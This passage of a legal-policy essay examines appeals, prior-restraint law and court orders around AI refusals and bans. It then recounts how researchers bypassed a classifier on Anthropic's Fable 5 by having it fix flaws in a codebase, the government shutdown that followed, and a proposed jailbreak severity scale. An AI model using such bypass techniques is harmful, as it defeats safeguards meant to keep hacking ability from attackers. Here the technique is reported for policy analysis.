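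OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers services including ChatGPT's chat interface and search function, and says users can challenge "certain" decisions through an internal complaint. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says only some aspects of Claude.ai are in scope, and describes Claude's training as a protection that also applies to the parts that are out of scope.

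On August 31, 2026, the European Commission named ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, elections and children. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, also lists yearly independent audits and data access for researchers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties concern risks across the whole service and don't give the programmer a right to have a person review one blocked request.

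The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) leaves open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself, but argues that it may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess anyway. If so, researchers could ask for data on wrongful refusals, which would help more with auditing than with any individual user's appeal.

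For now, a banned chatbot user depends largely on the company's own reviewers. The Appeals Centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no AI assistants. Anthropic's reviewers reversed about 11% of appealed bans in early 2026, well below the 30% to 39% reversed on platforms. Anthropic's bans may be more accurate, or its reviewers may be harder to persuade. Only someone outside the company could tell which.

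### When a takedown is the mistake

Action after the fact can be as unfair as a block in advance, especially when one person's complaint is enough to remove another's work. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act has addressed this problem since 1998. To be protected from copyright lawsuits, a website's operator must promptly remove material after a valid complaint. To be protected from claims by the person who posted it as well, the operator must notify them and accept a counter-notice, a sworn statement that the removal was a mistake. The operator then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant goes to court first.

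This gives the poster notice, a deadline and a remedy, and a judge can hear the dispute if the complainant persists. But the burden on the poster is heavy, since they must provide a name and address and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The wait is also long enough that if a rival wrongly gets a campaign video removed a week before an election, the video comes back after the vote.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the targeted material plainly didn't match the work the complainant claimed to own. Another 28.4% raised clear questions about their validity, for example because the use might have been lawful. These are doubts about the requests, not court findings. Still, the online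 services the researchers interviewed reported that counter-notices were rare.

Later evidence also suggests that many people who could win an appeal never try. YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* for the first half of 2021 shows that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of automated copyright claims but won about 60% of those disputes. The Appeals Centre found in 2025 and 2026 that platforms had been wrong in 52% of the content removals it was able to review.

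The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint, but it has no counter-notice process for users to contest a removal. It also protects platforms from liability when they remove material in good faith, even if the material was lawful. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warn that people could use false complaints to remove journalism, satire or legal pornography. Platforms have little reason to check complaints, because they risk a large fine if they keep an image up and face no penalty if they take it down.

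The critics are right that the law needs a way to correct false complaints, but copying the copyright procedure would be a mistake because it would put a real victim's image back online after two weeks unless the victim sued. A better procedure would have a person review the dispute within a few days, keep the image down in the meantime, and penalise people who knowingly file false complaints.

### Rules that nobody can disobey

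Someone can challenge a takedown in court, but several legal scholars have argued that design can remove even that possibility. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1999) observed that software regulates people much as law does, by determining what they can do. For example, copyright law lets a critic quote from a film, but copy protection may stop the critic from extracting the clip. The software has no test for whether the quotation is fair, and no judge rules on it.

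Zittrain (2008), in *The Future of the Internet*, extended the argument to devices that stay connected to their makers. In one of his examples, a court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to switch off the recording function in boxes already in customers' homes. Zittrain worried about what he called perfect enforcement, in which nobody can break a rule. This removes the chance for the authorities to overlook a harmless breach, for a jury to acquit, and for the public to notice that the rule is foolish.

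In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), Brownsword adds a moral objection to what he calls technological management. When a design determines what people can do, instead of leaving them to follow a law about what they ought to do, they have no chance to choose to do right. He doesn't reject all such designs, and he is readier to accept those that protect the basic conditions people need to live together.

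The argument applies closely to blocked AI requests. If a law forbade the programmer to write an attack program to test a repair, the programmer could write one anyway and argue in court that the law didn't cover people's own code. When a classifier blocks the request, the program isn't written, so there is no charge or hearing, and the company may never learn that its rule was wrong in this case.

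But the contrast with later punishment is less sharp in practice, because rules enforced that way are rarely tested either. Users appealed only about 4% of Anthropic's account bans in early 2026, and on large platforms there is only one outside dispute for roughly every 3,000 internal complaints. Testing a law by disobeying it also means risking a fine or prison, while a person who meets a block usually loses one answer and can try another model. And a company can challenge a law that requires blocking without breaking it first, as xAI did in Minnesota.

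The scholars' argument still applies fully to a restriction that the company neither shows nor discloses. Users have much more room to challenge a block they can see, and developers could give them more by letting them attach a short explanation for a person to read. This need not require many reviewers. In the earlier invented example, a classifier blocked 519 requests in a million. If users appealed at the same rate as Anthropic's banned account holders, reviewers would get about 18 appeals per million requests. Attackers would send some of them, so reviewers would have to check who was asking before they released an answer.

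## What does the law of prior restraint say about blocking in advance?

American courts are more suspicious of official orders that stop people from speaking (prior restraint) than of penalties imposed after a court has found their speech unlawful (subsequent punishment). A runtime classifier resembles a prior restraint and an account ban resembles a subsequent punishment, though neither comparison is exact.

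The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press from the US government, not from private companies, so Anthropic can block the programmer's question about a security flaw without violating it. The law of prior restraint applies only when a legislature, agency or court requires the block, or when officials push a company into it. But judges have spent almost a century identifying problems with deciding in advance what others may say, and some of those problems are the same whoever decides.

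### How the courts built the rule

The rule against prior restraint comes from a dispute over a Minneapolis newspaper, the *Saturday Press*. In 1927 it ran articles full of antisemitic abuse that accused local officials of tolerating gangsters. Minnesota law let judges suppress a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge forbade the publishers to produce another paper of that kind. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Officials could sue for libel over what the paper had printed, but the state couldn't suppress future issues. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as obscenity, incitement to violence and reports of troop movements in wartime.

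Forty years later, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Lower courts held up the articles for 15 days. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper by six votes to three, because the government hadn't justified the restraint. The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who asked in a separate opinion whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice Byron White also voted for the newspaper, but pointed out that prosecutors might still bring charges after publication.

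The closest case to an AI system answering questions about weapons is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, pieced together from interviews and public sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, and that allowing this would be an irreversible mistake. About six months later, another newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that no higher court ever reviewed the judge's decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. The case also illustrates how little blocking one source achieves once another offers the same help. This is also the main objection to strict classifiers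 on hosted models when open-weight models are nearly as good.

Those cases concerned orders against particular publications. Maryland went further and required a licence for every film. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors. The state conceded that the film would have received a licence, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It allowed states to keep licensing films if they met three requirements:

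- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the Constitution doesn't protect it.
- Before a judge rules, the censor may hold the film back only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland made the cinema owner sue the censors, when the censors should have had to go to court. The law also set no limit on how long the case could take. The Court doubted, too, that censors would judge their own decisions fairly, since their job is to censor.

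Officials can also suppress a book without the power to ban it. A Rhode Island state commission sent book distributors notices that listed titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the wholesaler was legally free to ignore the notices. The publishers had received no hearing, and the wholesaler had little reason to risk prosecution over a few titles among thousands.

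*Alexander v. United States* (1993) distinguished prior restraint from punishment. After a jury convicted the owner of a chain of adult bookshops and cinemas over seven obscene items, the trial court ordered him to forfeit the businesses and almost $9 million. The forfeiture included stock that no court had found obscene. He called this a prior restraint, but the Supreme Court disagreed because he could still open another bookshop with other money. In *Near v. Minnesota*, by contrast, the publisher would have been in contempt of court if he had published another scandalous paper. Whether an order is a prior restraint therefore depends on what the person may still do afterwards, however much expression the order has removed.

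### Is blocking in advance really worse?

In *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), Thomas Emerson gave the classic argument that blocking speech in advance restricts it more than punishing it afterwards. A licensing system covers everything people want to publish, whereas prosecutors pursue only a few cases. A censor can ban a work just by signing an order, while a prosecutor has to gather evidence and persuade a jury in public. The public can also judge a prosecution better than a ban, because people have had the chance to read the work.

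In *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (1981), Vincent Blasi argued that decisions made before publication are necessarily abstract. The judge has to guess at the effect of words that few people have read, and may overestimate the danger. Blasi also objected to the premise that speaking is so hazardous that people should need permission.

In *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), John Jeffries thought the category confused licensing by officials with injunctions, which are very different. He agreed that licensing deserves special suspicion, but he saw much less wrong with injunctions. A judge issues an injunction after hearing arguments, and can specify exactly what one speaker must leave out. A vague criminal law with a long prison sentence may silence far more people, because nobody knows in advance what is safe to say. But unlike someone who breaks an unconstitutional law, a person who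 disobeys an injunction usually can't argue in their defence that it was unconstitutional.

Jeffries is right that timing matters less than who decides, how much they review and whether anyone hears the other side. By that standard, a runtime classifier looks worse than an injunction, because it screens every request without a hearing and so has most of the features that troubled Emerson. But bans also do harm that logs don't record. A novelist who fears that a violent scene might lead to a closed account or a police visit may never ask for help with it.

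The judge in *Center for Democracy and Technology v. Pappert* (2004) could measure the damage from blocking in advance. A Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block child sexual abuse sites on the state's instructions. Providers often blocked a server's numerical address, which unrelated sites shared. Their efforts to block fewer than 400 sites also blocked more than 1.1 million innocent ones, and the judge struck down the law.

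In that case, the method of blocking did more damage than any misjudgement of content, and the state's targets may all have been correct. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time is far more precise than that method. The case more closely resembles a developer blocking a whole field, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions off limits.

In her 2020 article *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*, Emma Llansó, who worked for the organisation that brought the Pennsylvania case, argued that even a precise filter for online posts has the same basic fault. If every post must pass a check before anyone can see it, all speech depends on approval, however rarely the filter makes a mistake. A filter built for one purpose can also be used for others.

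Llansó's argument explains why a lower false positive rate can't fully answer a complaint about blocking. Accuracy still matters. A classifier that wrongly blocks one person in a million does much less harm than one that wrongly blocks one in a hundred, and some dangers are serious enough to justify the first. Her point is strongest when the government chooses the forbidden subjects, because users can't escape the rule by switching to another company.

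### When officials lean on a company

A government that wants to reduce some kind of speech often finds it easier to press the companies that carry it. In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), Jack Balkin explained why this works. If the law holds a company responsible for what its users say, the company is liable when it misses something illegal but loses little when it blocks something lawful, so it will block too much. Balkin calls this collateral censorship.

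The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could give OpenAI a similar incentive to ban and report too many people. Preventing attacks may justify this, but the people banned or reported needlessly won't be parties to the lawsuits.

The Supreme Court still applies the Rhode Island ruling. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it unanimously allowed the NRA to proceed with a claim that a New York regulator had coerced insurers into dropping the group as a customer. Officials may try to persuade a company to suppress speech, but they may not threaten it into doing so. Mike Masnick traces this distinction through the cases in a post on Techdirt's *1st amendment* page. The post also discusses the JAWBONE Act, a bill that Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz released in June 2026 to give people a better remedy against such pressure. People can use a remedy only if they know about the pressure, and an ordinary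 refusal from an AI system doesn't reveal it.

The company also has rights, and may be in a better position to sue than its users. In March 2026, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the US Department of War, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the judge found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. But the case protected Anthropic's own speech, and a company content to go along with the government has no reason to bring such a case for its users.

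### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

A law that requires AI companies to block answers raises a First Amendment problem only if the answers, or people's use of them, count as speech. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether they do.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution generally protects AI output. They base this on the rights of people rather than any rights of the model. Readers have a right to receive information, users have a right to create their own speech with the tool, and companies may be expressing themselves when they shape a model's answers. Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*. On this view, a law against chatbots criticising the president would violate their users' rights. Fraud and other speech that the law may punish gets no extra protection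 when a machine writes it.

Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). When a model writes an answer, he argues, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, because the company doesn't know what the model will write and the user who asked doesn't know the answer. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that speech requires an intention to communicate, which a language model lacks, and that users can't have a right to receive speech if there isn't any.

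The appeal to readers' rights is hard to dismiss. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, without asking whether its foreign authors had rights under the US Constitution. Salib and Atkinson can reply that the propaganda at least had human authors who meant to say something. Mark and Scher take a middle position and argue that a model has no speech rights but a person who uses it to write does.

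The answer may also depend on the output. An explanation of the programmer's flaw informs a reader, much as a textbook does. The commands an agent writes to break into a server are also text, but they matter because of what they make a computer do. A court could protect the explanation and let the government restrict the commands without deciding whether AI output in general is speech.

The main ruling so far left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Slides from George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quote the company's argument that her claims resembled failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. In May 2025, the judge let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights but, as the National Law Review reports, was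 not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this a "punt". The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Other courts may have to answer the question soon. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a federal case in which the widow of a man who died in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence. Such cases seek damages after the event, so a ruling against OpenAI wouldn't settle whether the government may require a block in advance.

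### A classifier as a censor

Suppose Congress required every AI company to run a classifier that blocks help with hacking, and a court decided that the AI's answers were speech. The classifier would easily meet one of the concerns in *Freedman*, which was delay. Maryland's censors could hold up a film for months, whereas a classifier takes milliseconds and lets nearly all requests through.

However, a fast decision does not make up for denying a hearing to the programmer whose request is blocked. *Freedman* allowed a brief restraint because a judge would soon review it, but the classifier's decision is usually final. Nobody has to prove to a judge that the request was dangerous, so the burden of challenging the block falls on the programmer.

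Courts couldn't review every block. A service with a billion requests a day would block 519,000 of them at the rate in the earlier invented example. A law could instead have a court approve the categories in advance and check samples of the blocks, with staff to handle individual complaints. This would be weaker than what *Freedman* requires, but much better than no outside review.

A refused request also restricts the user less than a classic prior restraint does. The order against the *New York Times* stopped it from printing its articles at all. A programmer whose request is refused can still write the program unaided, ask a colleague or try another model. A private company's refusal is more like a printer turning down a job. The difference shrinks if the law makes every company refuse the same requests, especially for people who can't do the work without help.

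The doctrine fits trained refusals even less well. A classifier may block a sentence the model has already written, but a model trained to decline never writes it, so a court has no text to release. A judge could review a law that required the training, but could restore the programmer's answer only by ordering the company to change the model or provide another one. If the developer has removed the relevant knowledge from the training data, even that order might not produce an answer quickly.

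The legal form of a requirement can also hide its effect. Minnesota's law against "nudification" tools threatens companies with penalties, which normally isn't a prior restraint under the definition in *Alexander*. But a company that wants to avoid the penalties has to block requests before its model makes a fake nude image, so users encounter a filter whether or not the law counts as a prior restraint. This supports Jeffries's complaint that the label is often a poor guide to what happens to speakers.

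xAI's challenge to that law has made little progress so far. Posts on Techdirt's *preliminary injunction* page report that the judge refused to pause it before it took effect in August 2026, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. Masnick argues there that the law is too broad, partly because it covers images made with the subject's consent. A later ruling also went against xAI over the delay, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). Neither refusal is strong evidence that the law is constitutional.

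### Licensing a model before release

A government could also forbid a company to release a model until an agency approves it. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, examine whether courts would uphold such a system. They compare it to the approval of new drugs and aircraft. A developer would have to show that a model was safe before training it, publishing its weights or offering it through an API.

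Mark and Scher distinguish this from a law that classifies AI research as secret. Research papers are clearly speech, so a ban on publishing them would be what they call a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to meet the very strict test from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks, even existential ones, would satisfy it. They present the wording of Justice Stewart's opinion as the Court's test, although only Justice White joined that opinion.

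Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient about licensing a model. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine. Their main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over export licences for encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on source code, but took care not to extend protection to all software. The court later withdrew that opinion, so the question was still open when the US government used export controls against Fable 5 in 2026.

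If the First Amendment does apply, Mark and Scher would treat licensing as an administrative prior restraint. Such a restraint can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They draw these safeguards from several cases. *Freedman* itself was stricter and required the censor to start the court case.

The fourth safeguard conflicts with Mark and Scher's own proposal. They want developers to make a safety case before starting work, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a regulator can refuse a licence whenever the developer's evidence is incomplete, the government doesn't have to prove much. Speed is also a problem, because testing a frontier model properly can take weeks or months, and Mark and Scher themselves worry that administrative procedure is too slow for AI.

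A licensing law could avoid both difficulties if courts considered it content-neutral, meaning that it regulates something other than the subject or message of speech. Content-neutral licensing doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards. A rule about protecting weights from theft would probably qualify. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon is harder to call content-neutral, because the examiner has to read the answers and judge their subject.

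Mark and Scher accept that courts may see some tests as content-based. The government would then have to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary. They find support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups, even about peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The government didn't have to prove that either of the groups in the case was about to attack the United States. That reasoning supports a narrow rule about biological weapons more than a general power to withhold models that seem too capable.

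Florida is seeking a broad restriction without a licensing system. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) dates the request to September 28. A judge would at least hear both sides before granting a lasting order. But an order against developing a model would come before anyone knew what the model could do, which is an extreme case of Blasi's problem of abstract decisions.

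### A court order to keep one user out

Judges can also turn an ordinary account ban into something closer to a prior restraint. This happened in California in April 2026, when a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT.

*Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), by her lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that a man used ChatGPT to encode a death threat and to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. According to the application, OpenAI's systems had flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and OpenAI had closed it. The company rejected his appeal, then reversed that decision the next day and apologised to him. Doe reported him in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she saw no action.

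Police arrested the man in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but in April he was released under another order because the state had taken too long to transfer him. Doe's lawyers then asked the court for several measures besides a ban. They wanted OpenAI to look for new accounts, tell Doe if the man tried to return, warn the police and other possible victims of any threat, and hand over his chat logs.

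On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6, when the court would consider a longer order. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he also gave OpenAI until April 17 to provide the logs to Doe's lawyers. OpenAI says it had already suspended the account on April 8. The order's main effect on the account was therefore to stop OpenAI from changing its mind again before the hearing.

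That small change matters in law because OpenAI may ban a user without involving the First Amendment, but a court that requires the ban is using government power. OpenAI raised this at the hearing, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. OpenAI argued that cutting somebody off from ChatGPT for every purpose was also too broad.

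The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post by Eugene Volokh, raises the further concern that the man was not a party to the case and so had no chance to defend his own rights. Volokh understood from an assistant who attended the hearing that the judge didn't discuss those rights. An earlier post (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) noted that Doe's lawyers hadn't addressed them either. Volokh accepts that an emergency order might be justified for someone who is seriously ill and has committed a crime, but doubts that a court should impose it in a separate case without hearing from that person.

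Doe's lawyers cited a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as evidence of violent plans. After reading the exhibits, Volokh thought the title more likely referred to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy, though he called this guesswork. If someone had represented the man, they could have raised this other reading before the judge ruled.

The order still compares well with *Freedman* because it had a fixed end date, a judge issued it, and Doe had to justify it. Few company bans meet all three conditions. Given the alleged death threat and the man's sudden release, a three-week suspension was reasonable, but the judge should have arranged for somebody to speak for him before extending it.

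Doe also wants a court to bar ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). This much broader restriction would affect every ChatGPT user, including a biographer writing about a historical figure's depression. Unlike the suspension, it would forbid a whole kind of answer before anybody had asked for it, so the objections to licensing apply much more strongly.

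### Europe's test for upload filters

European law allows blocking in advance more readily, but it sets strict requirements for the filter. The main ruling concerns Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which can make large platforms liable for copyrighted music and films that their users upload. To avoid liability, a platform must make its best efforts to block works that copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul this part of the law, arguing that it forced platforms to filter everything before publication.

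In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed that large platforms had no practical alternative to automatic filters and that such filters restrict freedom of expression. It still upheld the directive because the text contained enough protection for lawful uploads. Copyright owners have to supply the information a platform needs to recognise their works. Users can complain, have a person review the decision and take the dispute to an outside body or a court.

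The court also said that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression, and that the law can't require platforms to block material if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. A complaints process alone isn't enough, because an upload may lose its value before a mistake is corrected.

By this standard, a filter that recognises copies of a known abusive image is much easier to justify than one that judges the programmer's intentions. The image filter compares a file with something people have already identified, whereas the other has to infer a purpose from wording that a defender and an attacker might both use. A safety margin like Fable 5's would be harder still to justify if EU law required it, because the developer blocks requests in that margin while believing most are harmless.

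The ruling doesn't stop a company from choosing such a margin for itself, and it doesn't settle what the EU could require for biological weapons. The court was balancing free expression against copyright, and it might accept more mistaken blocks if the aim were to prevent mass deaths.

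## What happened when the US government acted on a bypassed classifier?

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models after learning that researchers had bypassed a classifier on one of them. The order came from a government department, took effect immediately and didn't need a judge's approval. Anthropic shut down both models worldwide. The public one, Claude Fable 5, was offline for 19 days and came back with a stricter classifier.

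### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept Mythos-level hacking ability from the public. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

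Amazon researchers found a narrower way to bypass the classifier. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which is close to what the programmer in the earlier example wants. The government learned of the researchers' report.

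At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Export controls limit foreigners' access to technology, even if they live in the United States. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

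The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. SpeechMap objects that the government ignored a procedure it had just created. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before release. But Fable 5 was already public when the bypass emerged, so the scheme would have been more useful a week earlier, before the model's release.

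Two weeks of talks followed. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their concerns. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

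The model with fewer safeguards came back first. The government could name the organisations that used it, whereas anyone could use Fable 5. In this case, the government trusted knowing who the users were more than it trusted a classifier. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the bypass gave an attacker

During the suspension, Anthropic checked whether the bypass had released anything that people couldn't get elsewhere. It found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried could also write the same demonstration of the exploit. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which the order did not restrict.

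This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report weren't dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique wasn't, because a prompt that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and reached only into the safety margin, but its announcement gives comparisons only for the flaws in the report. An independent test of the technique on flaws that only Mythos-class models can find would have been more convincing.

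Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. That matters because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

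The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that some of this work would temporarily go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Security researchers had trouble too. While writing Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, its author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, and the classifier sent the request to Opus 4.8.

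Testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate in its order. Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't support that.

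### The terms of the return

Reuters saw the letter in which Lutnick lifted the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the conditions that Anthropic had accepted:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

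The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. The second condition is very broad, since a new jailbreak, rival model or war could all count.

Anthropic also publicly promised to give the government early access to any model that significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, and to that model's safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its misuse reports with them before publication, and set aside computing power for government tests. These promises should make the safeguards easier for the government to check, but they don't give the public any new information.

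### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, the company published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

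Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The total determines a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

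Anthropic gives examples from both ends of the scale: a public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a standard database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The early ChatGPT prompt "Do Anything Now" was very broad because people could add it to almost any request and get an answer, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

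Reviewers may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or produces a single answer serious enough to require action.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak had enabled a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. Capability gain would get the top score of 4. Breadth would be 0, because the technique worked on only one flaw. With invented scores of 3 for ease of weaponisation and 1 for discoverability, the total would be 8. Reviewers could then raise the resulting level, because the breadth score does not reflect how many computers ran the software.

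If the same jailbreak found Log4Shell today, its capability gain would be 0, because every scanner detects that flaw. The jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even though the model had done the same thing.

The Amazon bypass would probably be CJS-0 as well. If every other model Anthropic tried could do the same work, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. An official who suspected that the technique could also uncover flaws that are harder to find would give it a higher score for capability gain. Both sides could have used the scale to see what to test, though it wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

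However, a company has helped design a scale on which its own worst incident would probably get the lowest score, which is awkward. The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because whoever scores the four axes can choose low numbers at the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have good reason to play them down. They want an outside organisation to receive reports, grade them and coordinate fixes, as one has done for software flaws since 1988.

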